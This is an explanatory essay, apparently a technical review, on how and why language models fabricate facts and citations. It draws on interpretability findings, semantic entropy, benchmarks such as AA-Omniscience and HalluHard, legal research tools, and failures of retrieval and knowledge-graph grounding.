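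Strengthening the feature for unknown entities made the chat version of Gemma decline questions about entities it knew, and strengthening the feature for known entities made it more likely to invent answers about names it didn't know. The features came from the base model, so instruction tuning seems to have taught the chat model to use a signal that pretraining had already produced.

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A group of features that leads the model to decline questions is on by default, and features for familiar names switch it off. The model says basketball when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but says it doesn't know when asked about "Michael Batkin", an invented name.

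The mechanism can fail when the model recognizes a name but can't recall the fact it was asked for. The researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, and the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which is by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton. They attribute this to Karpathy's name being familiar enough to switch off the refusal, although the model couldn't recall one of his papers. The paper it named is one of the most famous in the same field, and the model may have substituted it from a neighbour or given it as a default guess. The internal evidence explains only why the model answered at all.

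Something similar might explain the invented dissertations, because Kalai is well known in machine learning while the dissertation's title isn't. It would also fit the many confident errors about moderately obscure subjects. But the Anthropic study traced only a few examples closely, and its method satisfactorily explained only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

Huang and colleagues looked for a different warning inside Mistral-7B by decoding the most likely word at each layer. The final answer usually emerged only in the last 15 per cent of the layers, where its lead over the next most likely word grew from almost nothing to more than 4 logits, or odds of over 50 to 1. The pattern was much the same for confident answers whether they were right or wrong. This method shows only which word is ahead, so it could easily miss a signal about whether the name is familiar.

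### When every sample gives the same wrong answer

Another way to detect a fabrication is to ask several times and see whether the answers agree. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed a version called semantic entropy in *Semantic Uncertainty*. A program collects several answers, groups those that mean the same thing and calculates

$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of group $c$, which one can estimate from the share of answers in it. DeepSeek's three different birthdays give an entropy of $\log 3$, or about 1.1, which is the maximum for three answers. Ten answers of "Adam Levine" give zero, but so do ten answers of "Adam Smith".

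The method therefore measures disagreement between answers, and whether it detects interference depends on how many neighbours compete. If two neighbours' answers are equally likely, the samples split between them and the entropy is about 0.7. If one neighbour's answer has a 95 per cent probability, as in the associative-memory example, ten samples will all give that wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. The method can also miss default guesses if one answer is common enough. In a later paper in *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues (2024) accordingly limited the method to arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next.

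Post-training seems to make the method much less useful. Huang and colleagues measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. The figure was 78 per cent for base models and 51 per cent for instruction-tuned models, which is barely better than chance. They also sampled ten new answers to each question that a tuned model had got confidently wrong, and in 68 per cent of cases the model kept producing the same false name. Some repetition is inevitable, since they had selected these errors for their high probability. They did not check whether the repeated names belonged to neighbours.

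Repetition works better for references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for scholarly references, repeating each request three times. Of the references that a model gave at least twice, 89 per cent were real. Of those that at least three models gave, 96 per cent were real, though famous papers are the easiest for several models to get right. Comparing models should remove errors caused by accidental overlap, which probably differs from model to model. It is less likely to remove a false answer that is popular everywhere.

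### Wrong answers in the newest models

Fabrications about hard facts have become much rarer over the past year, but the measured rate depends on the denominator. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, consists of questions with short, exact answers on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. One question asks for the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, and "25" counts as partly correct. The models have no search tools, and the prompt states that abstaining is better than being wrong (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025).

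If $c$, $i$, $p$ and $a$ are the numbers of correct, incorrect, partly correct and unanswered questions, the benchmark's two main measures are

$$\text{net score} = 100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+i+p+a}, \qquad \text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{i+p+a}$$

The net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50 per cent. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model either got wrong or declined to answer.

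Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79 per cent, and the highest net score, 67, on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026. The difference between the two figures means that it gets about 12 per cent of questions wrong and leaves about 9 per cent unanswered or partly correct. Its hallucination rate is therefore about 12 out of 21, or 57 per cent, although rounding in the published figures means it could be from 51 to 63 per cent. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has a rate of 4 per cent.

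The table compares Fable 5.2 with an invented, more cautious model that also has a rate of 4 per cent but much less knowledge. It doesn't show that Fable 5.2 is wrong more than half the time.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79 | 50 |
| Wrong | 12 | 2 |
| Unanswered or partly right | 9 | 48 |
| Net score | 67 | 48 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |

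Fable 5.2 is the better choice if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one earns. The cautious model becomes better once a wrong answer loses more than 2.9 points, which is the penalty for a threshold of about 74 per cent. A low hallucination rate by itself is weak evidence of knowledge. For example, LFM3-1.7B, probably a very small model judging by its name, has the third-lowest rate on the list, at 8 per cent.

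The hallucination rate is also a poor measure of progress. In November 2025 the best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, had an accuracy of 36 per cent and a net score of 4.8, so it got about 31 per cent of questions wrong. Its hallucination rate was about 49 per cent, lower than Fable 5.2's, even though it gave more than twice as many wrong answers. OpenAI's GPT-5 was slightly more accurate, at 39 per cent, but its hallucination rate of 81 per cent means that it got about half of all questions wrong. The improvement since then is probably larger than the difference in scores, because version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy. The questions are meant to be hard for experts, so these figures are not estimates of how often chatbots fabricate in everyday use.

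Developers also publish rates from their own tests, which outsiders can't easily check. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it first reported a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent. Forlini (2026) found in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* that the figure had dropped to 2 per cent by that evening and was back at 4.2 the next day. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2 to 9.4 per cent and back. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact setup. Variation of that size is almost as large as Astra's 4.2 per cent rate. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the model's technical documentation doesn't even give the number of test questions.

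### Do the newest models still invent references?

In 2023 Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews on 42 topics and tried to find every work it cited. GPT-3.5 made up 55 per cent of its references, and GPT-4 made up 18 per cent. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated the test as part of a Stanford study of 50 well-known findings about language models, using 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely made up a reference, although some other models still did. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, interprets the results as showing that the best current models make up no references or almost none.

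Queen and Zou class the 2023 finding as expired, a label they use when the trend across models has fallen to a fifth or less of the original effect. A finding of 55 per cent can therefore count as expired while the rate is still as high as 11 per cent. They class fabrication in niche subjects and invented software package names as only weakened, so models may still fabricate rare facts even though fake references have nearly disappeared from general literature reviews.

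Other checks from 2026 give much higher rates. In Naser's audit, fabricated references ranged from 11 per cent (GPT-5-mini) to 57 per cent (Claude Haiku 4.5), and *GhostCite* (2026) reports a range of 14 per cent (DeepSeek) to 95 per cent (Hunyuan) across 13 models. In *Predictable Confabulations*, even DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly on the rarest topic.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of models. Naser tested several small, cheap ones and none of the models that Queen and Zou single out. Naser also used a stricter count, treating a reference as fabricated unless it closely matched a record. When an AI model with web search rechecked 75 of these supposed fabrications, it found that 8 were real. The type of request also matters. Every model fabricated more when Naser asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work, by 12 to 24 points. A literature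 review lets a model cite the famous papers it knows best, while recent papers have had less time to appear in the training text.

Settings may affect fabrication as much as the choice of model does. *Configuration over content* describes one commercial model that gave nearly perfect references with reasoning switched on but often fabricated them with it off. *GhostCite*, however, found that neither step-by-step reasoning nor online search had a consistent effect across models.

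*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 references from 2025 were hallucinated. These disproportionately credited already prominent scholars, as one would expect if models fall back on familiar names. Moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them.

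## How retrieval from documents fails

A model that searches for documents before it answers doesn't have to rely on what it stored in training. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, should help most with rare facts, because a search can find a fact that appears in only one document. It works very well for short questions with one clear answer. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1 per cent for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search on SimpleQA, a benchmark of such questions. By one estimate, about 3 per cent of the benchmark's own answers are wrong, so scores can't rise much further.

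Retrieval has more chances to fail on harder questions. Suppose someone asks where Ida Montgomery, a little-known judge invented for this example, studied law. The document collection holds an obituary that names her law school, a summary of her rulings that doesn't, and a long profile of a better-known judge, Ada Montgomery, who went to a different school. A search program turns the question into a vector, finds the passages with the nearest vectors, ranks them and puts the best few in the prompt. The language model then reads them, writes an answer and cites a source.

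### Turning the question into a vector

An embedding model, a neural network trained to place questions near the passages that answer them, converts the question into a vector, typically of 768 numbers according to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026). The program has already converted every passage in the collection the same way.

*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) points out that if a user misspells "Montgomery" as "Montegomery", the query's vector may not land near those of passages about Montgomery. An older method that compares short strings of letters works well here, since six of the eight three-letter strings in "Montgomery" also occur in "Montegomery". But it can't match "OKC" with "Oklahoma City", which embeddings place close together.

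Relying on embeddings alone reduced measured accuracy only slightly when the program kept enough candidates. In the same paper's tests on matching names, embedding search with 60 candidates did as well on average as both methods together with 30 each, though it was about a point less accurate on place names that came without a country or region. With only 30 candidates, embedding search did worse on every set of names.

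### The nearest passage may be about someone else

For a question vector $q$, the program returns the passages $p$ with the highest $\cos(q,p)$. If all the vectors have length 1, Ida's obituary ranks above Ada's profile only when

$$q \cdot (p_{\text{Ida}} - p_{\text{Ada}}) > 0$$

A retriever ranks passages by comparing dot products, much as a language model chooses between two possible next tokens. If two passages have nearly the same vector, a small difference in wording or length can decide which one ranks higher. Ada's profile may then enter the prompt, and the model may say that Ida attended Ada's law school. This is still a substitution, but the neighbour comes from the document collection instead of the model's weights.

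These systems tend to place similar people close together. *Learning Dense Representations for Entity Retrieval* (2019) describes one that gave each of 5.7 million entities a vector. An entity's nearest neighbours were mostly related entities of the same type and often shared part of its name.

Retrieval is worst for rare entities. *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021) found that DPR, an early embedding search, did significantly worse than BM25, a standard keyword search, on simple questions made from Wikidata. DPR's vectors were robust for common entities but did not reliably distinguish rarer ones unless it had been trained on the same type of question.

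A rare name that is hard for a model to remember is easy for keyword search to find, as long as the user spells it correctly. Ranking methods like BM25 weight each word that appears in both the question and a passage by roughly $\log(N/n)$, where $N$ is the number of passages and $n$ is the number that contain the word. In a collection of a million passages, "judge" might occur in 100,000 and "Ida" in 100. Their weights would be about 2.3 and 9.2, so a match on the first name would count four times as much as a match on the profession.

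Embeddings often capture that the answer should be a place, for example, without separating entities whose vectors lie close together. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* treats this weakness as a limit of their geometry, but the problem seems to lie more in what embedding models learn than in a lack of space. DPR improved when its training covered the question type, and 768 dimensions have room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular vectors. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) concludes that retrievers also have a long-tail problem, so adding one to a language model doesn't by itself fix the model's weakness on rare facts.

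An embedding model can also store facts in its weights. *Search-by-Answer Bias in Retrieval Models* (2026) notes that earlier researchers recovered words of the answer from such models' vectors. The question's vector may therefore already lean towards a particular answer. If that answer belongs to a neighbour, the search could favour passages that contain it.

*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes a real search that found the wrong person. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool named Luther v. Locke, a real case that Judge Brinkema decided, and then implied that another judge, Ellis, had written the opinion. The researchers think the name in the question had a vector similar to that of the court's order, which has a plaintiff called William Luther and uses the word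 "judge" nine times in about 900 words.

In one respect, this kind of error is easier to catch than one that comes from the model's weights. The passage still contains the other judge's name, so a model that reads carefully, or a user who opens the source, can detect the mismatch.

### Passages that never reach the model

A search can find the right passage but rank it too low to reach the model, because the program passes on only the first few results. *Association Is Not Similarity* (2026) used questions that need more than one passage to compare ordinary embedding search with a method that reranks the results. In one case, reranking moved a necessary passage about Ron Dermer from 49th place to 2nd. A model that reads only the top five results would have missed it without reranking.

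The researchers also inspected 50 questions for which both methods failed. In about 40 per cent of them, at least one necessary passage was missing from the top 100, so reranking those results could not have helped. In roughly 30 per cent, the passages were on the list but still ranked too low. In the remaining 30 per cent, the right passage was lost among passages about popular entities, similar to how a model can produce a famous answer instead of a rare one. These percentages come from a small sample of failures, so they don't show how often searches fail overall.

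In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how often the supplied text contained enough information to answer a question. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge this, and its judgements agreed with human labels 93 per cent of the time. For HotpotQA, whose questions often combine two facts, a program retrieved five passages from Wikipedia, which were sufficient for only about 44 per cent of the questions. MuSiQue, which combines up to four facts, comes with 20 passages per question, and these were sufficient about 45 per cent of the time. Even the web pages that people had picked for FreshQA, a set of questions about changing facts, were sufficient for only 77 per cent.

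If the obituary says only that the judge Ida Montgomery went to the same law school as her father, the program must search again to find out where he studied. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* gives a similar example from business. A user asks for the specifications of a project's server, but the project documents contain only the server's ID. A program that searches once returns a partial answer or none. Newer systems let the model search again using what it has found, but this helps only if the model detects that information is missing.

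### A relevant passage that lacks the answer

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if the information in it is enough to give a plausible answer to the question. A context can be relevant without being sufficient. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question about which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what the error means is highly relevant but doesn't name the laboratory, CERN. The summary of Ida Montgomery's rulings is insufficient in the same way.

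Models abstain less often when the prompt contains retrieved text. In tests by Joren and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84 per cent of questions without retrieved text and 52 per cent with it. The rate fell from 34 to 31 per cent for GPT-4o and from 100 to 19 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Part of this drop is desirable, because a model should answer when the text contains the answer. Gemini's figures apparently come from FreshQA, where the pages were insufficient for about 23 per cent of the questions. Gemini abstained on 19 per cent, which is close to that share, but the total doesn't show whether those were the questions with insufficient pages.

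Results on 115 questions that people had labelled are more informative. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of questions.

| Model | Wrong when context was sufficient (63 questions) | Wrong when context was insufficient (52 questions) | Abstained when context was insufficient (52 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2 | 19 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9 | 21 | 26 |
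| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 11 | 10 | 38 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 16 | 18 | 29 |

When the context was insufficient, the models answered 15 to 40 per cent of the questions incorrectly. Errors with insufficient context made up 19 of Claude's 21 wrong answers, so better retrieval could have prevented most of its errors. Half of GPT-4o's wrong answers came when the context was sufficient, and better retrieval alone wouldn't have fixed those. The sample is small, and newer models may behave differently from these, which date from 2024.

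The table doesn't show how the same models would have done without any passages. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10 per cent of questions wrongly with no context and 66 per cent wrongly with insufficient context. That comparison probably exaggerates the harm, because the lower figure seems to cover all the questions and the higher one only those with insufficient context, which may be harder anyway.

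Mistral 7B answered the same questions with and without passages. On MuSiQue, passages raised its correct answers from 7 to 29 per cent, cut its abstentions from 30 to 12 per cent, and cut its wrong answers from 64 to 59 per cent. On HotpotQA, wrong answers fell from 60 to 44 per cent, and abstentions rose slightly. Retrieval can therefore reduce errors overall even if it causes new ones on questions that the model would otherwise have declined.

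Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text makes a model more confident. They didn't look inside the models, but their suggestion would fit the mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a familiar name switches off the refusal to answer. A summary of Ida Montgomery's rulings could make her name look familiar without including where she went to law school.

Throwing away insufficient passages isn't a good solution, because the larger models still correctly answered 35 to 62 per cent of the questions paired with them. Some were yes-or-no questions, which a model can get right by chance. In other cases, the model had learned the answer in training, or it combined one fact from the passage with another learned in training.

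Fine-tuning also failed to make the model abstain more often. The researchers fine-tuned Mistral on 2,000 questions, replacing the answers to 400 that had insufficient context with "I don't know". Afterwards, it abstained on only about 2 per cent of test questions, compared with 12 and 9 per cent before. When they used the original answers to all 2,000 questions instead, it never abstained. The "I don't know" examples therefore had some effect, but not enough to offset the tendency to answer that the model learned from the rest of the training.

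### When the passage contradicts the model's memory

Even with the obituary in the prompt, the model may still answer from its weights. In the earlier example of an associative memory, the neighbour's answer scored about 5 logits higher than the correct one. If a passage simply raised the score of the answer it contains, it would have to raise it by more than that to change the outcome. A real transformer combines text and memory in a more complicated way, but a strong wrong memory should still be harder to override than a weak one.

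A model may be more likely to ignore a retrieved passage when the passage's answer resembles the one it remembers. In *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024), Ortu, Jin and colleagues put false statements in the prompts of some older models and examined whether the models repeated them or recalled the true fact. The models were more likely to recall the true fact when the false word was similar to the true one. Memory was right in those tests, but when a question is about a rare fact, the model may remember the answer from a nearby training example instead. That answer often resembles the correct one, so the same tendency would make the model more likely to ignore a correct passage.

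Magesh and colleagues expect a related problem in law. A general rule may have exceptions in particular courts or circumstances, and the training text probably covers the rule far more than any exception. A model could therefore follow the rule even when the search has found the exception. This resembles knowledge overshadowing, but the researchers raise it as a concern and don't measure how often it happens.

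A model can also go wrong by relying on a passage that is out of date. Lexis+ AI answered a question about abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court overruled in 2022. The answer matched the source it linked to, a different case that describes the *Casey* standard and that no court had overturned.

Joren and colleagues count a passage as sufficient even if the answer in it is wrong. Some of the errors they recorded with sufficient context arose because the source disagreed with the benchmark's answer. Telling a model to rely more on its documents would prevent errors from incorrect recall but add errors from incorrect documents, so the best balance depends on whether the model's recall or the documents are more reliable for a given question.

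### Real citations for wrong answers

A legal research tool shows clickable citations next to its answers. LexisNexis advertised the linked citations in Lexis+ AI as "100% hallucination-free". Magesh and colleagues tested Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, with 202 questions they had registered in advance. Eighty were general research questions, 70 depended on the jurisdiction or date, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

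They counted a response as a hallucination if it contained false information or cited a source that didn't support its claim. The second kind matters because a correct legal rule can still mislead a lawyer if the case cited for it is irrelevant. They counted a response as accurate if it was correct and properly supported, and as incomplete if it was a refusal or a correct answer without citations.

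The three tools hallucinated on between 17 and 33 per cent of the questions, less often than GPT-4 did without a legal database. Westlaw's tool had the highest rate, nearly twice that of the other two. It answered 42 per cent of the questions accurately, compared with 65 per cent for Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete responses to more than 60 per cent of the questions.

Among complete responses, Lexis+ AI was wrong or misleading about a fifth of the time, and Westlaw's tool 44 per cent of the time. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as rarely as Lexis+ AI over all the questions, but it answered so few of them fully that at least two fifths of its complete responses were wrong or misleading. A lawyer who receives a complete answer from it has much less reason to trust that answer than the overall rate suggests.

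These figures describe products from early 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version shortly after the test. The researchers also chose many of the questions to expose known weaknesses, so the rates may not match everyday use. The results still show that a link to a real document is weak evidence that an answer is right. The Wilgarten answer would count as free of hallucinations if the cited case only had to exist.

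### Long answers with web search

Fan and colleagues' HalluHard benchmark tests newer models on longer answers. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Some of the legal questions come from the study by Magesh and colleagues. After the model answers, another language model writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three answers. The model being tested must cite sources for its factual claims.

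To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 conversations in each of the first three fields and checked up to five claims per answer. A program searched for each cited source, read the full text where it could and judged whether the source existed and supported the claim. If either check failed, the claim counted as hallucinated. For programming answers, it instead looked for invented packages and functions, and counted the whole answer as hallucinated if it found any. The table shows the results for the two models tested both with and without web search.

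| Share hallucinated | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% | 54% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% | 38% |

Without search, a model has to remember a source for each claim as well as the claim itself. A true statement with the wrong source counts as a failure, so the 84 per cent rate is not the share of claims that were false. In an example from the paper, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but described the benchmark as covering time-sensitive knowledge, when its creators had chosen questions whose answers shouldn't change.

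Search halved the average rate for Claude and cut it by about 30 per cent for GPT-5.2. But the rate was 2 percentage points higher with search for GPT-5.2 on legal questions, and 3 points higher for Claude on programming. With at most 1,500 claims or 600 programming answers per result, gaps of that size could easily be chance. The checking program also makes mistakes. On a sample of more than 120 research claims, it agreed with people 97 per cent of the time about whether the source was right. It agreed with them 88 per cent of the time about whether the source supported the claim, compared with 93 per cent agreement between two people.

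Search mostly solved the problem of wrong or missing sources. On the research questions, the share of Claude's claims with a bad reference fell from 39 to 7 per cent, and GPT-5.2's fell from 28 to 6 per cent. But even with search, 30 per cent of Claude's claims and 52 per cent of GPT-5.2's went beyond what the source supported. GPT-5.2's rate may be higher because it cited research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedias. Many research papers are available mainly as PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results. Much like a model given an insufficient passage, a model that has seen only a paper's title and summary has a topic and a source to cite but has to make up the details.

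A smaller experiment in the same paper also suggests that models can do worse with a little information than with none. Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about real but obscure artworks and research papers, and about invented ones. The models declined to answer more often for the invented works and gave more wrong answers for the real ones. The researchers think that real works leave some traces in the training text, enough to encourage a guess but too few to support a correct answer.

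A model's own earlier answers can also mislead it, because they remain in the prompt. In the fields that required citations, hallucination rates rose during a conversation, and 3 to 20 per cent of the incorrect references in the first answer appeared again later. In programming, the rate fell, probably because the follow-up questions became narrower. If a model has already said that Ida attended Ada Montgomery's law school, that mistake is in the prompt alongside the new search results when the user asks a follow-up question about Ida's education.

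## How grounding in a knowledge base fails

A search program can mistake Ada Montgomery's profile for Ida's because it compares vectors. A knowledge base instead stores each fact as a separate statement with a subject, a relation and an object, such as *Pulp Fiction*, director, Quentin Tarantino. The object of one statement can be the subject of another, so the statements form a network, and many researchers call it a knowledge graph. Wikidata, which volunteers maintain, holds about 1.7 billion statements, according to Shen and colleagues. It gives every entity and relation its own identifier. The film *Pulp Fiction* is Q104123, while the general term "pulp fiction" is Q351718.

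### From a question to an answer

To use a knowledge base, a program has to turn the question into a query, usually in a language called SPARQL. *GRISP* (Walter and Bast, 2026) shows the steps for the question "Where was the director of Pulp Fiction born?" The paper's system, also called GRISP, first writes an outline of the query with ordinary names in place of identifiers. It then searches for "Pulp Fiction", and a small language model picks the film from the candidates. The system chooses the relation from those in the film's record, such as director, producer and screenwriter. It does the same for the director's place of birth, then runs the finished query and gets Knoxville.

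A chatbot still has to put the result into words, which may also be harder for rare entities. *TailNLG* (2026) reports that text about rare entities was generally less predictable to models than text about common ones, but the opposite was true for Gemma models, and other measures gave mixed results.

### Two people called Ida Montgomery

Suppose that a knowledge base contains two people with the same name. All the details in this table are invented.

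| Identifier | Person | Educated at | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 501 | Ida Montgomery, judge | Westbrook Law School | Newspaper obituary |
| 502 | Ida Montgomery, botanist | Northfield College | College register |

A user asks where the judge studied. The program should look up the object of the statement with subject 501 and relation "educated at". If it mistakenly uses 502, the botanist's identifier, the knowledge base returns Northfield College and cites the college register, which correctly shows that the botanist studied there. The chatbot then gives a precise but false answer, that the judge went to Northfield College, and supports it with a genuine source.

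The lookup didn't blend the two records, because the database compares identifiers exactly. A query about 501 can't return the school in record 502, however similar the two people are. The database behaves like an associative memory whose keys are all at right angles. Similarity causes errors one step earlier, when the program choosing the identifier picks a similar person's instead. A model answering from memory makes the same kind of substitution, and similar names caused the largest group of errors in the FactNet test.

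A program could check whether a query makes sense before trusting its result. Such checks usually rely on an ontology, a machine-readable description of the kinds of entity in a knowledge base and how they can be related. An ontology can rule out a query for a city's birth date, for example. *What Does an Ontology Catch?* (Orzechowski, Tawfiq and Kosciolek, 2026) tested these checks on UniProt, a database of proteins. The tests included 1,554 queries in which one entity had been swapped for another of the same type, which changed the answer. About 53 per cent of these queries still returned results. Most of the ontologies flagged between 0 and 6 per cent of the swaps. One written by a language model flagged 17 per cent, but it also flagged 29 per cent of correct queries. These checks would also miss the mistake about Ida Montgomery, because a botanist can have a college just as a judge can.

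### Finding a rare entity

Entity linking, the step that matches a name to an entry, is much less reliable for rare entities. *Think Before You Link* tests programs on matching a marked name to the title of its English Wikipedia article, using a text in one of five languages and an accompanying picture. The best system, which could search Wikipedia repeatedly, was right 88 per cent of the time. Its error rate was 8.4 per cent for common entities and 31.1 per cent for rare ones, defined as those in the bottom 5 per cent on any of 15 measures. For the 5 per cent of entities with the fewest page views, it was right 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 43 per cent for an earlier system.

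These figures overstate how often the system picked the wrong entity, because the test requires the exact title. About 28 per cent of the best system's errors involved the format of a name or a variant of a title. But completely wrong answers were also more common for rare entities (about 17 per cent, compared with 4 per cent for common ones).

In 72 per cent of the errors, the search never returned the right entity. In another 23.5 per cent, the search returned it, but the model chose another. One Indonesian text used "Kinabalu" to mean a parliamentary constituency. The search ranked the city of Kota Kinabalu first and the constituency ninth, and the model chose the city.

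The model that makes this choice may already represent the two entities differently. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) examined five older models' internal vectors for names that appeared in many sentences, and scored how cleanly the vectors grouped by entity, where 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.8 and 0.9 when one name could refer to several entities, and between 0.66 and 0.8 when one entity had several names. In one model, the vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together in the first layer but had separated by the eighth.

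Good separation didn't guarantee a right answer. The researchers inserted these vectors into a prompt for Llama 2 13B and asked which of two entities each one meant. The model was right about 74 per cent of the time at best, compared with 50 per cent for guessing, and its accuracy was only weakly related to how well the entity's vectors separated (correlation 0.18). In another test, they used different names for the same organisation when asking Llama 2 7B when it was founded and where it had its headquarters. The model gave its most common answer 71 per cent of the time when the names were similar, but only 39 per cent when they were very different, though each group had only 20 organisations.

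The separation scores probably overstate how well the models distinguish entities. Sakata and colleagues first compressed each vector to 20 numbers, using a method designed to find the directions that best separate known entities. The scores therefore show that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it. They also left out entities with fewer than five mentions, which are the ones a model is most likely to confuse.

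### Identifiers from memory

A language model can also skip the search and write an identifier from memory. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving models the name of a concept and asking for its identifier. For example, "kidney development" is GO:0001822 in the Gene Ontology, and the number can't be inferred from the name. The table shows the results for GPT-4, the best of the four models.

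| Source of identifiers | Right answers | Share of wrong identifiers that don't exist | Word overlap between the right and wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-10 (diseases) | 37% | 30% | 0.01 |
| Gene Ontology (gene functions) | 13% | 8% | 0.34 |
| Uberon (anatomy) | 1% | 16% | 0.03 |
| Wikidata (general) | 0.7% | 15% | 0.01 |

Most of the wrong identifiers were real identifiers for something else. A query containing one could run normally and return a true fact about the wrong subject.

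The last column shows whether the wrong identifier belonged to a concept with a similar name. It divides the number of words that the two names share by the total number of distinct words across both. "Heart valve morphogenesis" and "heart trabecula morphogenesis" share two of four words, so they score 0.5. GPT-4's average of 0.34 for the Gene Ontology suggests that it often substituted the identifier of a similarly named concept. Some of this overlap would arise by chance, because many Gene Ontology names contain the same phrases, such as "regulation of". But the weakest model, Pythia, scored only 0.15 on the same names, so chance probably doesn't explain all of GPT-4's score. The other three sources showed almost no overlap, so similar names explain few of those errors.

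Bombieri and colleagues also sorted the Gene Ontology concepts into 50 groups by how many web pages contained both the name and the identifier. GPT-4's accuracy rose almost perfectly with this count (rank correlation 0.98), and it got every identifier right in some of the most frequent groups. Unlike GPT-4, three weaker models tended to repeat the identifiers of common concepts when they were wrong, which looks like default guessing.

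In *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues, 2025), Mistral-Large had to answer 471 questions by writing complete Wikidata queries from memory. It wrote 447 queries that ran, but only 30 gave the right answer. When the researchers put the correct identifiers in the prompt, it got 279 of 460 right, or 61 per cent. Missing or wrong identifiers therefore caused most of the failures, but not all of them.

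Newer systems look up identifiers instead. *GRASP* (Walter and Bast, 2025) lets a language model search the knowledge base and run trial queries before writing the final one.

### The wrong relation

A query can use the right entity but the wrong relation. *Towards Researcher Agents for Knowledge-Graph Question Answering* (2026) gives an example from DBpedia, a knowledge base built from Wikipedia. The question was how many unique authors have written science fiction novels. The benchmark's query used the relation "literary genre" and returned 2,892. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 used "genre" and returned 1,116. DBpedia contains both relations, and they cover partly overlapping sets of works. The benchmark's query also appears to count an author once for every book, so the agent's lower number may be the better answer.

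Errors like this are hard to notice because the query runs and returns something plausible. On the questions that Shen and colleagues built from Wikidata, the most accurate model wrote valid queries about 94 per cent of the time, but its answers had an F1 score of only 41.4 out of 100. F1 combines the share of returned answers that are right with the share of right answers that the query returned.

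Orzechowski and colleagues found the same pattern when seven language models answered questions about UniProt. Only 2.5 per cent of the wrong answers came from queries that returned nothing. Two annotators examined 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged and agreed on the cause of 41. Of these, 21 came from following the wrong path through the graph, 13 from using the wrong filter or scope, and 2 from naming the wrong entity. The researchers had excluded ambiguous questions, so wrong entities may be more common elsewhere.

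The ontology that UniProt's curators publish flagged 19 per cent of the wrong answers but also 17 per cent of the right ones, so it was barely better than flagging answers at random. Asking the same language model to judge its own answer found errors better. However, when the models revised the answers flagged this way, they made more right answers wrong than they corrected.

### Single facts and longer chains

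A knowledge base should help most with questions that take several steps. One query can go from a film to its director and then to the director's birthplace, whereas a document search may have to run more than once. A question about a single fact takes only one step, so the result depends mainly on finding the entity and on whether the knowledge base contains the fact.

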